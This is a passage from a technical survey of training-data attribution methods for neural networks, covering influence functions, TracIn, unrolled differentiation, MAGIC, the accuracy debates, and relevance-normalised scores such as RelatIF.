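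The formula also assumes that the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, is plain gradient descent. Hammoudeh and Lowd call that assumption unrealistic. Momentum carries part of each gradient into later updates. Adam and its variant AdamW, the usual choices for language models, also divide each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. Suppose two parameters have typical gradient sizes of 1 and 0.01, and the gradients are (1, −0.01) for x and (0.01, 0.02) for z. The plain dot product is about +0.01, so x looks helpful. Dividing each term by its parameter's typical gradient size gives −0.01, so x looks harmful. Pruthi and colleagues noted that the derivation should change with the optimiser, but expected the checkpoint formula to stay the same.

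### Which layer to use

Full gradients of a large network take a lot of memory, so many implementations use only the last layer's gradient. For each example, this gradient is the outer product of two short vectors, the layer's input and the error at its output. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore the dot product of the inputs multiplied by the dot product of the errors, which takes very little computation.

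In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) argue that this choice gives poor scores for language data because of cancellation. If many examples pull a weight up and just as many pull it down, the weight barely moves, yet every example gets a large score through it. They measure cancellation by dividing the total length of the individual pulls by the distance the weights moved overall. In a small news classifier, this ratio was higher in the later layers than in the early ones, and higher still for the bias terms, which are constants added to each unit's input. Leaving out only 102 bias parameters noticeably improved the scores.

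They tested the rankings by deleting a test input's top-ranked proponents or opponents, retraining the model, and measuring the change in its output for the correct class. Deleting proponents should lower that output, and deleting opponents should raise it. For larger language models, they compared the last layer with the word embeddings, the first-layer vectors that represent each word.

| Task and model | Proponents deleted: last layer | Proponents deleted: embeddings | Opponents deleted: last layer | Opponents deleted: embeddings |
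|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT-small | −0.013 | −0.100 | +0.023 | +0.149 |
| News topics, BERT-small | −0.021 | −0.166 | +0.028 | +0.130 |
| Sentence entailment, BERT-base | +0.006 | −0.198 | +0.026 | +0.169 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | +0.001 | −0.030 | +0.003 | +0.033 |

The embedding scores need little computation because only words that occur in both texts contribute. For the entailment task, only the ten words with the largest gradients in each text were kept. The method does more than count shared words, because an embedding's gradient passes back through every later layer and so depends on context. The word "not" contributed 0.34 to the similarity of two sentences that both used it to negate something, but −0.05 when one sentence used it in "not only".

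Shared words still explain part of the gain. On toxic comments, a control that replaced the last layer's similarity with plain word overlap scored −0.067 when proponents were deleted, much better than the last layer. On entailment, where one word can reverse the answer, the control scored only −0.004.

The comparison is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. On the small news classifier, where Yeh and colleagues could test all layers together, deleting proponents gave −0.077 for the first layer and −0.065 for all layers, while deleting opponents gave +0.045 and +0.046, respectively. These results are good evidence against using the last layer alone, but weak evidence for preferring the first layer to the whole network. Yeh and colleagues add that the result may not hold for models with generative outputs.

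*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) challenges the cancellation explanation. Vitel and Chhabra added wrong labels to standard language tasks, removed the 30% of training examples with the worst influence scores, and retrained. Embeddings had low cancellation, but across layers, cancellation correlated weakly or not at all with the retrained model's accuracy. Early and middle attention layers usually worked best in the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, while embeddings worked best for TracIn on the smaller RoBERTa-Large. On Llama-3.2 1B, no layer or method beat removing examples at random.

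One paper measures how well influence scores help clean a whole dataset, and the other measures how well they explain a single prediction. Both find the last layer weak when scores are averaged, but this result depends on the averaging. When Vitel and Chhabra instead let each validation example and layer vote for the training examples to remove, TracIn on Mistral's last layer rose from 12th place to joint first.

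### Carrying a change through later updates

Unrolled differentiation keeps the later steps that TracIn drops. Removing x from a batch of size b at step t shifts the parameters by (ηₜ/b) gₜ(x). The next update starts from a slightly different place, so its gradient differs too, by the Hessian times the shift. A shift δ therefore becomes (I − ηH)δ after one more step. Repeating this to the end of training, at step T, gives

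influence of x at step t ≈ (ηₜ/b) g_T(z)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) gₜ(x).

If training used x several times, the contributions from each use add up. A factor shrinks the shift in directions where the loss curves upward and enlarges it where the loss curves downward.

For the 10 and z = 2, once training has settled at θ = 4, the last update contributes −1.5, the one before it −0.75, then −0.375, and so on. The total is −3, exactly the influence-function estimate. After two updates from θ = 0, unrolling gives −1.6, which has the right sign, unlike TracIn's estimate, but is still far from the true value of −0.375.

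Unlike an influence function, unrolling doesn't require training to have reached a minimum, and it can account for when training used x. But for a model with a billion parameters, storing 10,000 steps takes 40 terabytes at four bytes per parameter. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest model to which anyone had applied exact unrolling had 300,000 parameters.

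Their own method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments. Within each one it treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant and the steps as statistically independent, which turns the long product into a closed formula. For a segment of K steps with learning rate η, the part of x's gradient along a direction with curvature σ gets multiplied by

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ.

With η = 0.1 and K = 100, a curvature of 10 gives 0.1, the same as dividing by the curvature. A curvature of 0.001 gives about 10, whereas an undamped influence function would give 1,000, because training didn't last long enough for the parameters to move that far in such a flat direction. The formula behaves much like damping with λ = 1/(ηK), so an influence function is roughly SOURCE with one segment. The length of training can therefore be used to choose λ, which people otherwise set by hand.

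Each later segment multiplies the effect by e^(−ηKσ), using its own values. With the same η and K, almost none of the effect remains along a direction with a curvature of 1, while 99% remains at 0.001. This lets SOURCE estimate what an example from an early training stage contributes to a model that has since trained on other data. An influence function computed at the final parameters cannot separate the stages.

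Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and fitted EK-FAC curvature at each, which takes about six times the computation of an EK-FAC influence function. Averaging the parameters within each segment reduces the number of fits to one per segment. Because SOURCE averages over the order of the data, it estimates the expected effect of an example, not its effect in one run.

### Differentiating one run exactly

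Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, instead estimate influence for one particular run. They fix the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice, so the final loss on z depends only on the weights given to the training examples. They then differentiate backwards through the whole run, treating each update like a layer in a very deep network. One backward pass gives the derivative of that loss with respect to every example's weight.

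The REPLAY algorithm makes this feasible by keeping only a few training states in memory and recomputing the others. The number it keeps grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. In practice, explaining the prediction for one input z takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a small image classifier, this took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, much faster than TRAK or EK-FAC for a single input. But explaining 1,000 predictions separately would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, while TRAK and EK-FAC would need hardly more than they do for one.

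MAGIC computes the derivative exactly but still predicts the effect of removing data by linear extrapolation, so on the four numbers at convergence it would be as far off as an influence function. The extrapolation works well for small removals. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data and repeated the run, predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 for the image classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more of the data, up to 20%.

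MAGIC also requires that a small change in the data weights change the derivatives only slightly, which isn't true of many standard training procedures. One fix is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but this leaves out the influence of the data used in those steps.

Long runs from scratch remain a serious problem. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to a language model with 86 million parameters that learned arithmetic over 30,518 steps. The derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step as it passed backwards through training, or by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the whole run, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth gave finite scores, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22, not clearly better than chance. On windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation was 0.86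 to 0.99, while for gradient dot products at a single checkpoint it was near zero.

Lee and colleagues also compared rankings of the same training blocks across runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and found correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. A very accurate account of why one run produced a prediction may therefore be almost no help in predicting which individual examples would matter in another. Patterns by data type did repeat, with worked examples and basic arithmetic facts accounting for an unusually large share of both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

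*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents two algorithms that reduce the computation needed to explain many inputs. Each backward replay processes a weighted combination of inputs. The algorithms choose informative combinations and estimate each input's influences from the results. MAGE is designed to recover the influence values themselves, and SPELL is designed to predict the effects of removing data. Both need fewer replays than there are inputs, but their results are approximate.

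### Where the errors come from

In *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) separate three sources of error: a formula that doesn't match the training procedure, the first-order approximation, and hardware effects such as rounding, which were small. For their ground truth, they removed an example from a single update and repeated the rest of the run.

The largest mismatch was in the optimiser, because existing unrolling formulas assume plain gradient descent even when AdamW trained the model. Deng and colleagues derived a version that tracks AdamW's momentum and scaling as well as the parameters. The table compares its rank correlation with the ground truth to the older formula's.

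| Model trained with AdamW | Learning rate | Plain-descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small digit classifier | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional digit classifier | 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

On the small digit classifier trained with plain gradient descent instead, at a learning rate of 0.001, the old formula scored 0.707 and the AdamW formula 0.047. So the gain comes from matching the formula to the optimiser, and neither formula is better in general. The AdamW formula takes about three times the computation and working memory.

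Even with the right optimiser, a correlation of 0.205 is poor. Most of the remaining error comes from the first-order approximation, and this error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run. The AdamW formula ranked examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested when the batch was used near the end of training. Deng and colleagues also derived an error estimate that needs no retraining. On the digit classifiers, its rank correlation with the true error was 0.83 to 0.89, so it can indicate which scores to distrust.

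They also recommend looking only a few steps ahead. To select training data, they score each candidate by its predicted effect on validation loss K steps later. On the small digit classifier, the best K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 at 0.0001. With Llama 3.2-1B, selecting half the data this way gave a test perplexity of 1.89, compared with 2.15 for TracIn scores computed after a full run. Lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. A short horizon suits data selection better than explanation, because an example's effect a few steps later may differ from its effect on the finished model.

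The methods also differ in what someone must have saved from training, which often decides the choice for a model that already exists.

| Method | Checkpoints | Curvature | Access to the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | The final one | Yes | None beyond the training data |
| TracIn | Several | No | Learning rates |
| SOURCE | A handful, such as six | Yes, for each segment | Learning rates and number of steps |
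| Full unrolling | Every step | Yes, at every step | Batches, learning rates and optimiser states |
| MAGIC | A few at a time, with the others recomputed | Only through differentiating each update | An exactly repeatable run, replayed for each input |

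## How accurate are influence estimates for neural networks?

Researchers test influence estimates by removing training examples, retraining the model, and correlating the measured effects with the estimated ones. They remove either one example at a time or many at once.

### Two yardsticks

To calculate the leave-one-out correlation, one picks an input z and some training examples, retrains the model without each example in turn to measure its influence, and correlates these measurements with the estimates. The Pearson correlation is 1 when the measurements, plotted against the estimates, lie on a rising straight line. The Spearman correlation, or rank correlation, compares only their order.

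For the influence-function estimates on the four numbers, with z = 2, the Pearson correlation is 0.98 and the rank correlation is 1, but every estimate is off by at least 31%. A high correlation therefore supports the ranking of examples but not the estimated size of the changes in loss.

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, comes from the TRAK paper. One trains models on random subsets of the data, often half of it, and records the loss on z each time. The predicted loss for a subset is the full model's loss plus the estimated influences of all the examples left out. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses across the subsets, usually averaged over many inputs. The four numbers have six subsets of size two:

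| Kept | Left out | Predicted loss on z = 2 | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3, 10 | 2 + 0.5 − 3 = −0.5 | 0.125 |
| 1, 3 | 2, 10 | 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 1, 10 | 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 1, 10 | 2, 3 | 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 | 6.125 |
| 2, 10 | 1, 3 | 2 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 4 | 8 |
| 3, 10 | 1, 2 | 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.5 | 10.125 |

The LDS here is 0.90. The first predicted squared error is negative, which is impossible, but only its rank affects the score.

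If the effects of single examples added up, the Pearson correlation over all subsets of a given size would equal the Pearson correlation over single examples. In practice, random variation between training runs matters less with subsets, because removing half the data changes the loss far more than removing one example. But removing half the data is a drastic change, and a sum of single influences misses the joint effects of examples that support each other.

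### The finding that estimates are fragile

Koh and Liang showed that influence functions could match the results of retraining for an image network with 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, asked whether this holds for other networks.

The first experiments used Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They compared the estimated and measured influence of the top sixth of the training examples on the test flower with the highest loss. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 when training used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when it didn't. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

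The correlation also fell with depth and had dropped considerably by eight layers. As depth increased, the largest curvature of the loss rose, and the formula became worse at predicting how far the parameters would move. Because these estimates used the exact Hessian, a poor approximation to its inverse can't explain the decline.

Basu and colleagues tested larger networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss, then measured the influence of the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence. The table gives rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay, ordered roughly from shallowest to deepest.

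| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The overall decline is clear, but these networks differ in much more than depth. Weight decay didn't always help. On CIFAR-10, the highest-loss correlation for ResNet18 was 0.69 without weight decay and 0.42 with it.

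The correlations also depend on which training examples are chosen. For the small convolutional network, they were much lower for examples at the 30th percentile of estimated influence than for the top 100. This is a smaller problem for explanation, which mostly uses the highest-ranked examples, than for methods that need a score for every example.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations between estimated and measured influence were below 0.15 for two test images. But Basu and colleagues doubted their own measurements of influence. They had measured a training image's influence by training the finished model for two more passes through the data without that image. When they did the same with all the images included, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing a single image.

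*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined these experiments and how researchers validate influence functions. It attributed part of the apparent fragility to the evaluation's design, and concluded that regularisation such as weight decay isn't enough to fix the rest.

### A different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argued in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence functions estimate the effect of a local change near the trained parameters fairly accurately, but not the effect of retraining from scratch. They divided the difference between influence estimates and the results of retraining into five parts.

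The warm-start gap arises because a network's loss has many minima, so retraining from the original random parameters may reach a different minimum than continuing training from the finished model. The proximity gap comes from damping, which keeps the parameters close to their current values.

The non-convergence gap comes from stopping training early. Suppose training on the four numbers stopped at θ = 3. Continuing without the 10 takes θ to 2, a fall of 1. But continuing with all four numbers would have taken θ to 4, so removing the 10 makes a difference of 2. Comparing the new model with the old one mixes the effect of removing the 10 with the effect of training for longer. Bae and colleagues consider the effect of longer training a nuisance, and argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining to the extent that they leave it out.

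The last two parts are errors in the ordinary sense. Linearisation error comes from replacing a curve with a straight line, and solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian product only approximately.

Removing the first three parts leaves the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF, the target that Grosse and colleagues later adopted. It is the set of parameters that minimises

average of D(θ) over the training data − (1/n) · loss(x, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖².

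D measures how far the model's output on a training example moves from its current value. For squared error, it is half the squared distance. The first term keeps the predictions close to their current values, the second raises the loss on x, and the third keeps the parameters near θ̂. D is smallest at the current outputs, so θ̂ minimizes the first term even if training stopped early.

To measure the five parts, Bae and colleagues trained a model on all the data, then deleted 20 random training examples one at a time. For each deletion, they separately retrained from the original starting parameters, continued training from the finished model, and minimised the PBRF objective. They did this for logistic regression, several image networks, an autoencoder and a small language model. In logistic regression, all five parts were small. In the neural networks, the first three accounted for most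 of the difference, and the last two were usually at least ten times smaller. The table gives rank correlations between the influence-function estimate and each kind of ground truth on MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
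| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be distinguishable from zero, so the differences between networks in the first two columns could easily be due to chance. The correlations in the PBRF column are clearly higher. For LeNet, the Pearson correlation with the PBRF was 0.93 but the rank correlation was only 0.52, which suggests that the estimates got a few large effects right and put many small ones in the wrong order.

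The two papers disagree in places. Basu and colleagues reported that continuing training from the finished model gives similar results to retraining from scratch, whereas Bae and colleagues found a substantial warm-start gap. Bae and colleagues also found that linearisation error fell as networks became wider, and that depth had no strong relationship with any of the five parts. Some of the disagreement probably comes from which examples each group removed. Basu and colleagues removed those with the highest estimated influence, whose effects should be larger and easier to measure than those of random examples.

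Bae and colleagues' defence also concedes a major limitation. For finding mislabelled data, the PBRF may be as useful as retraining, because both can identify examples that are hard for the model to fit. But whether a model would still have made a prediction if it had not been trained on x is a question about retraining, and the first column of the table gives no evidence that influence functions can answer it.

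### Noise from the random seed

Accurate influence estimates can correlate weakly with retraining results because retraining is noisy. Suppose the true influences of different examples on z have a standard deviation of 0.001, while random variation between two training runs has a standard deviation of 0.003. If each influence is measured with a single pair of runs, perfect estimates would have a correlation of only about 0.32 with the measurements. Averaging 100 pairs of runs for every example would raise the correlation to 0.96.

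Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this noise directly. To make the retraining feasible, they used very small datasets: 150 training images of three kinds of digit, and 500 images from CIFAR-10. They trained ten models on each dataset with a given example and ten without it, and kept the last five checkpoints of each model. Between models, they varied either the random starting parameters or the order of the data.

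For each pair of a training example and a test example, they then calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing an average effect at least as large as the one observed if the true effect were zero. If no training example had any effect, the p-values would average 0.5. With a two-layer convolutional network and random starting parameters, the average was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10. Varying only the data order lowered the averages to 0.025 and 0.487, so the starting parameters were the larger source of noise.

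Influence estimates were noisier for more complex models. On the digits, when only the data order varied, the average p-value rose from 0.025 for the two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer network and 0.786 for a vision transformer. The transformer is a larger kind of image model, but it had about as many trainable parameters as the three-layer network.

These p-values probably overstate the noise. Nguyen and colleagues used the same seeds to train models with and without an example, which cancels part of the variation, but their variance formula also compares models from different seeds. That would explain average p-values above 0.5. Still, someone explaining one model's prediction usually has no second model from the same seed to compare it with, and it would be useful to know whether the explanation holds across seeds.

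Some pairs did have consistent effects across runs, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend using influence estimates only for those pairs. Influence functions and gradient dot products helped somewhat to identify them, because the variance of their scores correlated with the variance of measured influence. The cosine of the angle between two gradients was less helpful. Its average p-value on the digits was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for retraining, so its scores were stable even when the true effects varied.

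In the digit experiment with random starting parameters, no method's average score correlated with average leave-one-out influence. The scores correlated much better with the effect of one additional training step on x. This fits Bae and colleagues' view that the estimates describe a local change. Noise may also have contributed to the lack of correlation with leave-one-out influence, since ten seeds are not many for measuring such small effects.

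### Influence on a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues include this randomness in the definition of influence. Training draws a model from a distribution that depends on the dataset, and they define the influence of x as the difference between the distributions with and without x in the dataset.

The most familiar measure of that difference is the change in the average loss on z, which the LDS also tests when it averages over runs. But suppose that with x, half of all runs give a loss of 1 and half a loss of 3, while without x every run gives a loss of 2. The average influence is zero, yet x makes the model's behaviour on z unpredictable. A measure based on variance would detect this, as would the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

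Mlodozeniec and colleagues found such cases in practice. In a small regression task, removing the example that most affected the distribution of predictions shifted their average only modestly but made them vary much more from run to run. A different example had the largest effect on the average. On MNIST, they used influence functions to find examples whose removal would reduce the variance of predictions while barely changing the average, and retraining confirmed these effects.

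One view is that leave-one-out retraining is noisy but not invalid. An influence estimate should only have to match the distribution of results across retraining runs, so a low correlation with one retrained model doesn't count against it.

The framework also gives influence functions a meaning when the loss has many minima. Training models from many seeds and shifting each one's parameters by (1/n) H⁻¹ g(x) approximately samples the distribution of models trained without x. The main justification is a proof linking the formula to unrolling. In a regression task on the strength of concrete, the correlation between the formula's predictions and those from unrolling reached about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions that the formula ignores contributed very little.

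A separate proof assumes that training draws parameters with a probability that falls exponentially with the loss, and that this distribution is concentrated on the lowest minima. Under these assumptions, the influence function gives the smooth shift of the parameters that best matches the distribution training would produce with slightly less weight on the training example x. The proof also requires, among other things, that the loss on x be the same at all of those minima.

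Both proofs concern very small changes in the weight of x. In a real network, removing x entirely might send some runs to a different minimum, and a derivative can't predict that jump. So although the distributional account explains why one retrained model is a poor test, it doesn't eliminate the warm-start gap.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

If noise were the only problem, fixing the seed would make the estimates accurate. MAGIC fixes the seed, and for random 1% removals it gets correlations of at least 0.96, which Chen and colleagues call near-perfect. These are far higher than the correlations for retraining in the fragility dispute, but they come from removing groups of examples rather than single ones.

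Ilyas and Engstrom argue that predicting one particular run is harder than predicting the average run. If a method predicted individual runs perfectly, averaging its predictions over seeds would perfectly predict the average run, but a method that predicts the average may fail on every individual run. However, averaging MAGIC over ten seeds would take as much computation as 30 to 50 training runs for each prediction.

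Influence estimates can be inaccurate even when the seed is fixed. Deng and colleagues also replayed the same run, but the rank correlation for their AdamW formula on the convolutional digit classifier fell from 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 to 0.09 at 0.001. The drop comes mostly from the first-order approximation, and seed noise can't explain it.

Better curvature estimates can make influence functions more accurate. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) trained small networks of varying depth and width, for varying lengths of time, on 1,617 images of digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. They compared approximations to the Hessian that add one simplification at a time: dropping the network's own curvature, ignoring interactions between layers, and factoring each layer's block as K-FAC does. More faithful approximations consistently gave better influence scores.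 Most of the error came from K-FAC's estimates of how strongly the loss curves along each direction, which EK-FAC corrects.

This is consistent with Bae and colleagues' finding that solver error is small, because they used LiSSA, which avoids K-FAC's assumptions. It is harder to reconcile with *Under the Influence*, which found no clear benefit from EK-FAC's correction in GPT-2-type language models. But that paper compressed the gradients and scaled them to equal length, which may remove some of the information the correction adds. It also scored methods by whether they found training sentences with a particular grammatical or factual property, which tests relevance rather than agreement with retraining. The benefit of better curvature estimates is therefore well supported for small classifiers but uncertain for language models.

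In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several language-model tasks and found consistently poor performance in most settings. They attribute this partly to errors in the inverse-Hessian product and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. They also fault the definition of influence functions, because a change in a model's parameters doesn't reliably correspond to a change in its behaviour.

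More computation could reduce the first problem, and longer training or a different target could address the second. The third would remain even with an exact inverse Hessian. For instance, removing a training example may slightly raise the loss on an answer without changing the text that the model generates. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the user wants to explain the loss or the text.

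### Do the methods agree with one another?

Retraining large language models many times takes too much computation, so another approach is to compare attribution methods with each other. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026). Four methods used gradients, including one adjusted by the Hessian, and the others compared the model's internal states, text embeddings from separate models, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, then compared the methods' scores on 1,000 training documents for each of the 35 fine-tuned models.

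Gradient-based and embedding-based methods, which use different kinds of information, produced rankings with negligible correlation, and this was broadly stable across models and datasets. A fast text-similarity search is therefore a poor way to reproduce a gradient-based influence ranking. Even among gradient-based methods, rank correlations were weaker than one might expect. Hessian-adjusted scores, for example, had almost no rank correlation with plain gradient similarity.

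Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. For each input, they drew 2,000 random pairs of documents, fitted a simple classifier to 80% of them and tested it on the rest. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only between pairs of methods of the same kind. It was high between plain and Hessian-adjusted gradients, even though their rank correlation was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth take this as evidence that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents even when their full rankings differ.

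A less reassuring explanation for the high accuracy is that two methods sometimes rank training examples in opposite orders. The classifier has a single weight, fitted separately for each input, and that weight can be negative. If two methods order 90% of pairs in opposite ways, the classifier learns to reverse the scores and reaches 90% accuracy. If the methods gave similar rankings for some inputs and reversed rankings for others, we would expect high accuracy with an average rank correlation near zero. A reversed ranking could still be useful to someone who knew it was reversed, but anyone who took it at face value would mistake the strongest opponents for the strongest proponents.

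## Are the most influential examples relevant to the prediction?

The training examples that an influence function ranks highest often have no obvious connection to the input. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, trained a small network to guess which language a surname comes from. It correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian, and the training examples ranked as most strongly supporting that prediction were Tokovoi, Nasikan, Bakai, Mihailutsa, Jugai and Mikhailutsa. All six are labelled Russian in the training data, but the network classifies them all as Japanese. They may well have pushed the network towards answering "Russian" in general, but they don't help a reader see why it gave that answer for Vasyukov, as names ending in "-kov" might.

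### Why the same examples keep coming first

Barshan and colleagues also found the strongest proponent of a logistic regression model's prediction for each of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Only 2,704 different training images appeared in the results. The model gave the correct labels of these images an average probability of 0.168, so most of them are hard for it to classify.

The influence-function formula explains the repetition. Write a(x) for H^(−1/2) g(x), which is the gradient of x rescaled by the curvature. The estimated influence of x on z is then

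(1/n) a(z) · a(x) = (1/n) × length of a(z) × length of a(x) × cosine of the angle between them.

When we rank training examples for one input, the length of a(z) is the same for all of them, so the ranking depends on the length of a(x) times the cosine. Suppose that for one example, a(x) has a length of 2 and points in the same direction as a(z), so the cosine is 1. For another, a(x) has a length of 50 and the cosine is only 0.05. The first example scores 2 and the second scores 2.5, so the second ranks higher even though it is barely related to the input. It will also rank above the first for any other input with which it has a cosine above 0.04.

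The squared length of a(x), divided by n, is the estimated self-influence of x. Examples with high self-influence therefore tend to rank higher on every list of influential examples. In a classifier, these are mostly examples with a high loss, because the gradient is proportional to the gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. With two classes, an example whose label gets a probability of 0.01 has a gap 99 times as large as one whose label gets 0.99.

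Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues saw this effect in a network trained on CIFAR-10 (*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, 2020). Influence functions ranked only the very few training images with extremely long gradients as most relevant, whatever the test image's class.

### Limiting an example's total effect

An influence function measures how much the loss on z changes when x gets a fixed amount of extra weight. RelatIF, by Barshan and colleagues, instead limits how far the model's parameters may move and ranks examples by how much each can change the loss on z within that limit.

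If x gets extra weight ε, the parameters move a distance of |ε| times the length of H⁻¹ g(x). With a limit of δ on that distance, the largest allowed weight is δ divided by the length of H⁻¹ g(x). Multiplying this weight by the change in loss per unit of weight, and dropping the constant δ, gives the score

g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x) / length of H⁻¹ g(x).

A second version limits the expected squared change in the loss across examples drawn from the model's own predictions. Its score is

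influence of x on z / √(self-influence of x).

This removes the length of a(x) from the ranking and leaves only the cosine. For the four numbers from the first section, the influence-function estimates for z = 2 were +1.5, +1, +0.5 and −3. The second score turns them into +1, +1, +1 and −1. An example can only push a single parameter up or down, so only the sign remains. In a network with many parameters, examples can push in many directions, so the score can still separate them.

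The table shows how many different training images ranked first for at least one of 10,000 test images, and the average probability the model gave to their labels.

| Method | Different images, digits | Mean probability, digits | Different images, CIFAR-10 | Mean probability, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 2,704 | 0.168 | 2,279 | 0.431 |
| RelatIF, limit on parameters | 8,582 | 0.929 | 8,264 | 0.918 |
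| RelatIF, limit on losses | 8,776 | 0.938 | 8,336 | 0.931 |

For the name Vasyukov, RelatIF returned Gasyukov, Tsayukov, Tzarakov, Tzayukov, Haryukov and Tsarakov. For a red truck that an image classifier mistook for a car, RelatIF returned red cars of a similar shape and shade. These cars are proponents of the predicted label, "car". They would presumably be opponents of the true label, "truck", because raising the probability of one class usually lowers that of the others.

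Retraining shows that the original ranking is at least partly right. For 100 test digits, Barshan and colleagues removed the top-ranked training image and retrained the model. Removing the influence function's choice raised the loss on the test digit by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0084 to 0.0086 for RelatIF's choices, a difference well within the margin of error. But the influence function's choice moved the parameters about ten times as far and had more than ten times the effect on losses across the training set. Using RelatIF therefore reduced the effect on the test digit only slightly, if at all, and selected examples that were much more specific to that digit.

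This experiment used logistic regression, where influence functions work well. The normalised score also does not measure the size of an effect, so an example that the model fits almost perfectly can rank first even if removing it would change nothing. Someone debugging a dataset may want the unusual examples that RelatIF hides. Barshan and colleagues suggest showing that person both the RelatIF ranking and the ordinary influence ranking.

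### Cosine similarity and the class tests

A simpler remedy is to drop the Hessian as well and rank training examples by the cosine between g(x) and g(z). Hanawa and colleagues compared this score with others on six datasets of images, text and tables, using two tests of whether the top-ranked example would look sensible to a user.

In the identical class test, the top-ranked training example must have the class that the model predicted for the input, so an explanation such as "this is a cat because of this dog" fails. For the harder identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two new ones and trained a model to distinguish only those two. The top example then had to share the input's original class, which the model never saw as a label. According to *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), a random choice passes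 either test with a probability of one divided by the number of original classes, if those classes are equally common.

| Score | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| RelatIF, limit on losses | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine of last hidden layer | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of raw inputs | 0.669 | 0.621 |

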